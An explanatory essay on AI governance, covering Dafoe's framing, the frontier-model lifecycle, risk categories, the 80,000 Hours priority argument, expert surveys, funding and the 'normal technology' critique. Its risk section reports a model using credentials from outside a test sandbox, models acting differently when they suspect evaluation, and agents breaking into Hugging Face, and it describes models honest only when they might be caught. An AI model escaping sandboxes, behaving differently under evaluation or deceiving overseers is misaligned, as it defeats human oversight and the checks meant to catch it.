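# Why some researchers treat AI governance as a high priority, and what institutions advanced AI would need

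## What is AI governance, and what would it have to manage?

AI governance is the set of norms, rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of improving them. It includes laws, regulators, the internal policies of AI companies, the publication habits of researchers, technical standards and agreements between states.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, wrote several of the field's early texts. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes the field as the study of how humanity can best make the transition to a world with advanced AI, and which institutions would help people make good decisions along the way. His chapter of the same name in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* gives the term two senses. In the descriptive sense, governance is the policies, norms,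 laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, whether well or badly. In the normative sense, it is the aspiration that these produce good decisions, which for Dafoe means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. Because someone always decides how AI is built and used, the complaint that AI has "no governance" makes sense only in the normative sense.

"Advanced AI" has no fixed technical meaning. Dafoe used it for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those that existed when he wrote, and he deliberately did not tie it to any particular ability. Its meaning therefore changes over time, and a system that would have counted as advanced in 2020 may be an ordinary office tool in 2026.

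AI safety research is a neighbouring field with the same broad aim. Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), distinguishes the technical question of how to build AI from the question of which institutions and circumstances surround the people who build and use it. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon is safety research, while deciding whether a company may sell that model before anyone outside has checked that it refuses is governance. Work in each field can help the other. If rival developers feel less pressure to race, their safety researchers get more time, and a technical method for checking what a rival is doing can make an agreement possible.

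Governance is broader than regulation. In his Handbook chapter, Dafoe gives the example of self-driving cars. A traffic safety agency can set requirements, but most of the work falls to others: courts must divide liability between maker and user, insurers must price the risk, and manufacturers must agree on standards. Countries also gain if their rules match.

### The life of a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts prepared with nominees from over 30 countries, describes how training, the developer's first step, works. Developers gather vast amounts of text, images and other data, then run it through a neural network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This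 phase sets the values of the network's adjustable connections, called weights. A second phase, post-training, rewards the model for wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments can affect training through the supply of chips and data, but the developer chooses what to train, how large to make it and when to begin.

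Testing follows training and overlaps with it. Developers check whether the model has reached capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that call for further safeguards. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that three outside bodies tested the next version before release: the UK government's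 AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR, and Frontier Design. Anthropic still decided what their findings meant for its own thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the new version's test results, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the company's judgement on biology but rejected its judgement on a threshold for accelerating AI research.

AI companies usually give a new model to their own staff before customers, a practice called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be deployed this way first, in a setting where governance "appears absent". The developer decides who inside the company uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards switched on. As an example of how far internal use can get ahead of what the public sees, Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI had sped up research inside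 Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, which concerned an internal model rather than the one Anthropic then put on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with drug regulation. A drug company must submit trial protocols and results to the American regulator before and during testing, when people understand the risks least, whereas an AI developer's legal duties apply mainly once it releases a system to outsiders.

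Limited release gives only selected users access to a model. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations must apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for direct access to it. Fable, which is on general release, has classifiers that detect and block risky requests, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Anthropic decides which applicants to approve and how the classifiers are set. In early testing, it recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is as robust as before. As far as published accounts show, nobody outside the company had to approve this large change in what the public can ask the model to do.

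The developer sets the date, price and terms of use for a model's general release, and competition affects all three decisions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another. If the developer runs the model on its own or rented servers, it can still monitor for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the product after release.

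Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it, and no single party is in charge. Bengio and colleagues say such open-weight models have large benefits for research and for users with few resources, but they also list drawbacks: nobody can recall the model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one monitors them. Even if the developer keeps the weights secret, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training a cheaper "student" model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

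### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Misuse means that a person uses AI for a harmful purpose. For example, Anthropic's lower weapons threshold describes someone with modest training and bad intentions who uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon they couldn't have made before. The remedies target that person by denying access, refusing the request or punishing the act.

In an accident, the AI system itself behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The extreme form is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Developers now test for small signs of it. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing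 environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. This large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The company had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures in 2026 of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

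In his Handbook chapter, Dafoe answers readers who find runaway AI far-fetched by comparing it to the political problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties under control. Societies have always faced this problem, and their patchwork of methods sometimes fails, as in a military coup. He expects the two problems to merge as AI makes some of these organizations more powerful.

Structural risk is harder to picture because the harm can occur without anyone being at fault or anything malfunctioning. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe explains it with the combustion engine, which helped bring about urban sprawl, the fast armoured offensives of the Second World War, strategic bombers and climate change. Negligent engineering doesn't explain these outcomes, few drivers meant any harm, and the engines worked as designed. If one manufacturer had refused to build them, another would have, and the suburbs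 would still have spread. The harm came from what the engine made cheap or militarily decisive, and from how millions of people and a few dozen governments then responded to one another.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the danger would shrink if one person behaved better. It often would for misuse and accidents, but mostly would not for structural risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that some of its missiles would survive a first strike. If AI-assisted analysis of sensor data let a rival find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system could fire a weapon. They present this as a possibility to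 examine, and when they wrote, it was unsettled how plausible it was.

Real events often mix the categories, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also notes. In early 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a person, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky stops would make the car look worse than its competitors, while a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better software alone would not have removed that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts usually relieve such pressure by imposing rules and liability on every competitor at once. No such authority exists between countries.

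Bengio and colleagues similarly sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their "systemic" risks are effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement, and are not quite the same as "structural" risks. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" instead means large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

In his chapter, Dafoe proposes working out what institutions are needed by starting from an externality, which is an effect of someone's action that falls on others, and asking whether an existing body could manage it. That body would need authority over the territory and subject matter concerned, and it would have to legitimately represent the people affected. It would also need the technical skill, organisational competence and influence over material incentives to change behaviour. A traffic agency comes close to meeting these conditions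 for self-driving cars. The further a problem lies from any competent and legitimate institution, the harder it is to adapt, and some adaptations fail even where the public benefit is plain. Dafoe's example is the free digital distribution of out-of-copyright books through American libraries, which copyright law blocked even though a willing provider could have supplied it.

### From research agendas to law

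Dafoe circulated the first draft of his research agenda in July 2017 and published the full version in August 2018, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called scholarly attention to the subject negligible. The agenda divided the work into the technical landscape, the politics of AI among firms, governments and publics, and "ideal governance", the question of which arrangements people would choose if they could. Dafoe illustrated the urgency with a hypothetical case in which a leading laboratory concludes that one big push could, within 6 to 24 months, yield superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering, and perhaps AI research itself. The governance problem was to be ready for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. Governments were already publishing national AI plans, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted nearly 20 by early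 2019. The research field remained small. Dafoe estimated in 2020 that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of its research lay in trained people, credibility and connections, and the rest in the written answers.

Public policy caught up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned the international report that Bengio chairs. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from 2023, already catalogued proposals for licensing regimes, controls on inputs such as chips, temporary or permanent pauses, and new international institutions. Companies also wrote their own policies, and in 2025 twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve.

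Most of these arrangements were voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that by February 2026 a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. During that year, some frontier developers themselves called for mandatory rules, though they have a stake in what such rules contain and whom they burden.

Several abilities in Dafoe's 2018 scenario are no longer hypothetical. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) that its model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours. Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. In another company experiment, described in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude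 Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a basic operating system that starts up on a laptop. These are Anthropic's claims about products it sells, though an engineer at Mozilla, which works with Anthropic on Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. The models are weaker at other tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent on a test of routine business workflows, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which led with 53.9. Anthropic's biology evaluation, as quoted by Mowshowitz, found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new.

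## Why do some researchers rank it among the most important problems?

Many technologies need governing, and most of them appear on nobody's list of the world's most important problems. Dafoe made the larger claim for AI in his 2020 essay. He expected AI to bring some of the most consequential changes of the coming decades, and he thought its governance would become one of the most important global issues while relatively few people worked on it. Others have since filled in the argument, above all 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which careers do the most good. The argument has five premises:

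1. AI may change the world as much as steam power or electricity did, or more.
2. Some of the possible outcomes are catastrophic, and some of those are permanent.
3. Institutions affect which outcome occurs.
4. Few people work on the problem, given its size.
5. Additional work makes a good outcome more likely.

The conclusion depends on all five. For example, a very large problem would not be worth anyone's career if nobody could influence it, and one more person would add little to a solvable problem that many people already work on.

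### What supports the premises

The case for a very large change rests on history and on a feedback loop. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* points out that wealth and population barely moved for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. It suggests that AI could bring a similarly large change because, unlike an axe or a steam engine, an intelligent machine can learn any task, including AI research. Probably fewer than 10,000 people now do frontier AI research. If a model could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of such engineers, who would help build the next model. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, estimates that this loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and could possibly compress ten. The speed-up of about 1.9 times that METR estimated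 inside Anthropic is a much smaller effect of the same kind.

Most forecasters expect less dramatic change. 80,000 Hours concedes that mainstream economic forecasts and financial markets still imply growth much like that of the past, and some scholars expect AI to spread slowly enough for existing institutions to absorb it. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, asks readers to imagine telling a hunter-gatherer about cities and aircraft. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a prediction because it sounds strange, but it isn't evidence that this one will come true.

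Loss of control is one route to a permanent catastrophe. Developers cannot write goals directly into a neural network. They reward behaviour that looks right, so a model that is always honest gets the same reward as one that is honest only when it might be caught. The two become harder to tell apart as models become more capable. A second route is that people could use AI to hold power without broad support. Dictators today need the loyalty of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems did most of the work of an army, one person could control it, and this check on tyranny would disappear. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (80,000 Hours, 2025) adds the possibility of "secret loyalties", in which developers train a system to serve its true controllers while it appears to serve the public.

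A comparison between two hypothetical nuclear wars shows why permanence matters to the argument. The first kills 99 per cent of humanity but civilisation recovers, while the second kills everyone. The second is only about 1 per cent worse if we count just the people alive today, but far worse if we also count future generations, because there won't be any. Philosophers call a risk existential if it threatens extinction or some other lasting destruction of humanity's potential.

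Institutions can affect the outcome because governments can relieve the competitive pressure that leads developers to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) lists tools the American government could use: a budget of about $6.4 trillion a year, taxes, regulation, antitrust law and the power to make companies put government contracts first. These tools give the government leverage, but it may not use them well.

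The claim that added work helps has the weakest support. 80,000 Hours asked mid-level and senior American officials whether they had ever made a large difference, and most could give an example. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, and others said they had redirected billions, but the organisation could not check these stories. The officials also said they had more often stopped a harmful policy than caused something remarkably good, which suggests much useful governance work leaves no visible result. 80,000 Hours calls a governance career high-risk, with a significant chance of little impact.

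### Dafoe's three perspectives

Dafoe wrote his essay partly to show that the case for prioritizing AI governance doesn't depend entirely on a single superhuman machine, though critics often assume it does. He described three ways of picturing advanced AI.

The superintelligence perspective centres on a possible AI agent whose cognitive abilities would far exceed those of humans. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell have written books or essays from this perspective. It fits best with a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself rapidly and one system or its owner gains a decisive advantage. People who hold this view should focus on helping the few groups most likely to build such a system acquire a good safety culture, sound organisation and the right expertise. The view raises two governance problems. The first is how to ease the race between developers. The second,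 which Dafoe calls "constitution design", is how the winning developer should share control over its superintelligence and the wealth that comes from it.

The ecology perspective considers a worldwide population of AI systems rather than a single agent. Some of these systems are like agents, and others are more like services or corporations. Eric Drexler expects many narrow services, each superhuman at its own task, and thinks they would be easier to build safely than one general agent. Robin Hanson has described a world in which machine workers displace humans economically without a single moment of takeover. From this perspective, it makes less sense to watch only the leading laboratory, because researchers also need to study how systems interact and how competition selects some over others.

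Most economists and policy analysts are closest to the general-purpose technology perspective, which sees AI as a successor to steam, electricity and computers. Even unremarkable AI could lower labour's share of income, make surveillance cheap, concentrate markets in a few firms and shift military power. Work on these effects requires economists, lawyers and international security specialists, and assumes that existing social systems are the most likely place to intervene.

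Catastrophe is possible under each of these views, even without machines that are smarter than people. If a technology is expected to make one state much stronger in ten years, that state cannot credibly promise its rival that it won't exploit its future strength, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Dafoe also describes "value erosion", in which intense competition puts anyone who gives up some performance to protect privacy, equality or another good at a disadvantage to those who don't. Over a long period, the good may vanish even though nobody wanted it to. He calls such indirect causes existential risk factors and compares them to smoking, because a campaign against cigarettes can prevent more cancer deaths than money for chemotherapy.

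Since nobody knows which picture is right, Dafoe recommended a broad range of work. He wanted the field to have close links to computer science, social science and policymaking rather than work in isolation. He admitted that this makes priorities harder to set, because someone who gives every scenario some weight can rule out few topics.

Viewing AI as a general-purpose technology gives good reasons to govern it but weaker reasons to rank it above problems like malaria, because a technology can deserve serious regulation without being the best use of the next charitable dollar. The high ranking depends on how likely the worst outcomes are and how much an extra person or dollar can do about them.

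### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours compares problems on three factors. Scale is how much harm the problem does or could do. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it. Tractability, also called solvability, is how far additional effort would reduce it. The factors multiply, so a low score on one can cancel a high score on another.

A simple model shows why neglectedness carries so much weight. Suppose that every doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. The benefit then grows with the logarithm of the resources R, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to

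scale × tractability ÷ R.

If two problems are equal in scale and tractability but one receives 1 per cent as much money, an extra dollar does about 100 times as much good on the less funded problem. 80,000 Hours uses this reasoning to suggest that work on AI risks is "plausibly" another 100 times more effective than work on the best global health programmes, which it already rates at 100 times the value of work on a typical American social issue. It also cautions against trusting such large ratios, because the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve and any extremely high estimate has probably been inflated by errors.

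80,000 Hours currently ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as the top three problems, and considers them nearly tied. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank below them. AI has led the list since 2016, but the organisation added power concentration near the top only in June 2025. Because the list ranks problems rather than remedies, AI governance appears instead among the organisation's recommended careers, as a way of working on the two AI problems and, less directly, on pandemics and war.

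80,000 Hours says this ranking depends on several assumptions. It thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn the range of tasks humans can, may arrive soon and have lasting effects. It also gives great weight to existential risks, values all future generations, and accepts work that may well achieve nothing if the expected benefit is high. Without those assumptions, factory farming and global health would rank higher, and if it also set aside animals, global health might come first. Concern for future generations affects the ranking less than critics often suppose. If 80,000 Hours set aside both that concern and animals but still expected transformative AI as early as 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top because of the danger to people now alive.

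One weakness of the ranking is that the organisation's views on problems unrelated to AI, such as malaria or factory farming, rest mainly on older research. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on the transition to general AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. It calls its focus on AI "a significant bet" and acknowledges that progress might stall or the risks might prove smaller than it fears.

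### What AI researchers say about catastrophe

The scale of the problem depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so advocates often turn to surveys. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 50 per cent date was 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey.

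Respondents disagreed about the consequences, and many were themselves uncertain. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome (the survey's example was human extinction). Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

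AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that 97 and 95 per cent of respondents answered the survey's two types of question that mentioned extinction, so the answers did not come only from a worried few. The group assigned questions on most other topics at random, so fewer people answered each one, but they were still an unbiased sample of those who took part. Random assignment cannot show whether researchers who ignored the invitation would have answered differently.

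The answers also depended on phrasing. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but the date for the same chance that all *occupations* would be fully automatable was 2116. The questions are not identical, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain if respondents had a stable forecast in mind. Their extinction estimates deserve at least as much caution.

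People who work on the risk full-time give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, agreed to share their estimates publicly. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. These people know the arguments well, and many chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing, so their estimates reflect both expertise and selection. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given 10 to 20 per cent for extinction within 30 years, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

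The surveys show that concern about catastrophe is common among people who build AI, but not how large the risk is. They contain almost nothing about how much any institution would reduce that risk.

### People and money

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing risks from AI, and that about 1,000 work on alignment and control, the technical fields that try to make AI systems act as intended and to limit the damage if they don't. The second estimate draws on a 2025 count of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time workers. The non-technical workers are in policy, governance or advocacy, so the technical total is closer to 600. The same analyst counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, so the non-technical group grew fivefold in three years.

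All these numbers are rough. The analyst counted staff at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out some Chinese groups and academics who do similar work under another label. The count also includes people at broad research institutes who spend much of their time on other questions about AI.

Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the number of people working on it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a charitable funding platform, lists what the main donors gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025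 and expects to give $250 million in 2026. All the listed funders together total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Only part of this money is for governance.

For comparison, 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $6 billion to $10 billion a year as of 2024, and investment in more powerful AI at hundreds of billions. It believes that only tens of people work directly on one part of the field, preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, which it ranks among its top two problems.

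### A worked example

Suppose donors spend $1 billion over ten years on an international body to inspect frontier developers, and it lowers the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. 80,000 Hours cites charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, so the inspection body looks 24 times as cost-effective. The body's cost and its effect on risk are invented for illustration.

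The tenth of a point is the product of three guesses, which the table varies: the size of the risk, the chance that the body works at all, and the share of the risk it removes if it does.

| Illustrative case | Risk of extinction | Chance the body works | Share of risk removed | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 8 million | $125 |
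| Much smaller risk | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 0.002 | 160,000 | $6,250 |
| Much weaker body | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |

The malaria charity comes out ahead in the last two cases. Debate usually centres on the size of the risk, for which there are at least surveys. Nothing comparable exists for the two columns about the body's performance, and those numbers could be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone noticing. They could even have the wrong sign, if inspections gave false reassurance or pushed developers to work in secret. For people alive today, the result therefore depends most on what the institution would achieve.

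Counting all future generations equally multiplies the benefit in every row by about a million. This uses a deliberately oversimplified figure from 80,000 Hours, which assumes one generation per century for 100 million years. Even the weakest body then easily beats the malaria charity. As long as the body does more good than harm, the value placed on future people determines the answer, and the other guesses hardly matter.

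Percentages can also mislead. 80,000 Hours equates cutting such a risk "by 1%" with saving about 80 million lives, which is correct if the risk falls by one percentage point. Cutting a 5 per cent risk by 1 per cent, to 4.95 per cent, would be equivalent to saving about 4 million lives.

### What governance research produces

Dafoe uses a two-stage model to explain how research on institutions can be useful even if their effect is so uncertain. Research first creates assets, which later help a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state make an important decision well. These assets include written answers to specific questions, trained advisers, a shared understanding of the risks, and experts with enough credibility and connections to be present when the decision is made.

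Dafoe contrasts this with what he calls the product model, which values research only for its written answers. That model suits a well-defined problem such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where success means a usable product. He says researchers help to sustain this model because promising a concrete result helps them win grants and their careers depend on publications. For AI governance, he estimates that the other assets make up 80 per cent of the value of research. His main example is the international control of AI. A blueprint written years ahead would almost certainly fail because it would depend on details of technology and politics that nobody can yet know. The attempt to control nuclear weapons was similarly shaped by the details of 1945 and 1946. But people who had tried to write a blueprint would be much better prepared when the time came.

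The papers may still be important. Dafoe thought that judging people on the quality of their research might be the best way to train good advisers, much as governments fund basic science on its merits and gain a skilled workforce as a by-product.

The 80 per cent figure is one person's judgement, and Dafoe led a research centre that stood to gain if funders shared it. The model also makes failure hard to detect, because a field can add staff and prestige for a decade before anyone learns whether its advice is any good. The growth in non-technical staff since 2022 therefore shows that the field has built the kind of asset Dafoe wanted, but not whether decisions have improved.

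### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who objected to the 2023 survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming any mechanism, and that its scenarios didn't make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when. Another critic wanted a careful analysis of particular risks, followed by policies to reduce them, instead of a question about how much to worry. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know what most of the surveyed researchers believe.

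Van Erven is right that the numbers are guesses, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests, but setting priorities doesn't require accurate ones. In the worked example, the inspection body matches the malaria charity once the risk of extinction reaches about 0.2 per cent, if the other guesses hold. Anyone who rejects the investment because the risk is too small must believe the risk is below that level, which is also a guess about probability. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that people who refuse to compare problems still end up with priorities, chosen without much thought.

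The reply has a limit, because if people could assign a 0.2 per cent chance to any frightening story, the method would direct money to whoever told the most frightening one. The demand for a mechanism is therefore reasonable. The routes to loss of control and to concentrated power described above are at least specific enough to study, and developers can test for early signs of loss of control.

### Do present harms deserve the effort instead?

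Van Erven also called talk of extinction a smokescreen that draws attention away from "mundane but much more urgent issues". Dafoe himself lists uses of the kind critics have in mind. AI systems already help to make decisions about employment, loans and criminal sentences, and authoritarian governments use them to shape what people say online. The harms from such uses have identifiable victims, and a legislator can usually tell whether a remedy is working.

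Defenders of the priority argument reply that the two kinds of work support each other. 80,000 Hours recommends working on current AI policy to gain expertise and build trust before harder negotiations, and expects early decisions to constrain later ones. Researchers' concerns also span both areas. In the 2023 survey, more than half of respondents thought AI-driven misinformation warranted substantial or extreme concern.

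This answers part of the objection. A regulator that learns to audit a hiring algorithm could use those skills on a more dangerous system. But a rule against discrimination in hiring does not address a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory, and a parliament that spends a year on one subject has less time for the other. Settling whether warnings about extinction crowd out present concerns would take evidence on how legislators, journalists and funders divide their attention.

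The dispute also comes mostly from different forecasts of when, or whether, transformative AI will arrive, and is less about present against future people than it first appears. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 regards extinction as a danger to people now living, including the victims of today's harms, while someone who thinks such systems are a century away or impossible will naturally put the known harms first.

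### Is the field still neglected?

Governments, company heads and large donors now discuss catastrophic AI risk openly, so the claim that the problem is neglected is much weaker than it was in 2018. Under the simple model above, in which each doubling of resources produces equal progress, growth in funding from $570 million to $1.85 billion cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 30 per cent of what it was. 80,000 Hours agrees that it would have to lower a problem's rank as attention to it grew.

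Anthropic's stock-market debut may bring far more money to AI governance. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the debut price. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027, and they and the founders may prefer to fund global health or animal welfare.

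Defenders point out that resources on the other side have also grown. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". People newly convinced of the problem's importance have also been slow to fund work on it. The July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

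The source of the money may now matter more than the amount. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, depends on funding from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety funding is waiting for the AI companies' stock-market listings. A field that exists partly to criticise those companies would then rely on their share prices. Some funders have taken precautions. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and Coefficient Giving by default donates its equity in AI start-ups to a malaria charity so that its policy grants stay free of financial interest. Independent money for governance can therefore remain scarce even while total spending on AI safety rises quickly.

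## What if AI is an ordinary technology that existing institutions can absorb?

The argument for making AI governance a high priority starts from the premise that AI may change the world as much as steam power did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI may be transformative but reject most of the alarm about it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they class AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean a tool that people can keep under control and whose largest effects take decades to arrive. They think people can keep AI under control without a technical breakthrough or drastic policy. The essay gives their median forecast, without probabilities, and leaves out military AI.

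### Why a fast invention can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate activities that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and the technology diffuses as more of them do so and as workplaces, habits and laws adapt. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A better model does not make the law firms reorganise faster.

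"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical case. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy.

AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool, which the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,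 which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool could partly rely on doctors' own judgment that a patient had sepsis.

AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but the process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap". Other limits apply even where safety is not at stake. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which faster computers cannot speed up.

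They also doubt that AI could suddenly automate most of the economy, because once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. The two authors expect both the benefits and the risks to come mainly from putting AI to use, so they say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

### Capability and power

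Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that an advanced AI system should be compared with a group of people who also use AI. They think such a group would match an AI system working alone at most real tasks. Chess is an exception because speed decides the outcome. In the few practical jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already automate only the part that needs it and leave people in overall control.

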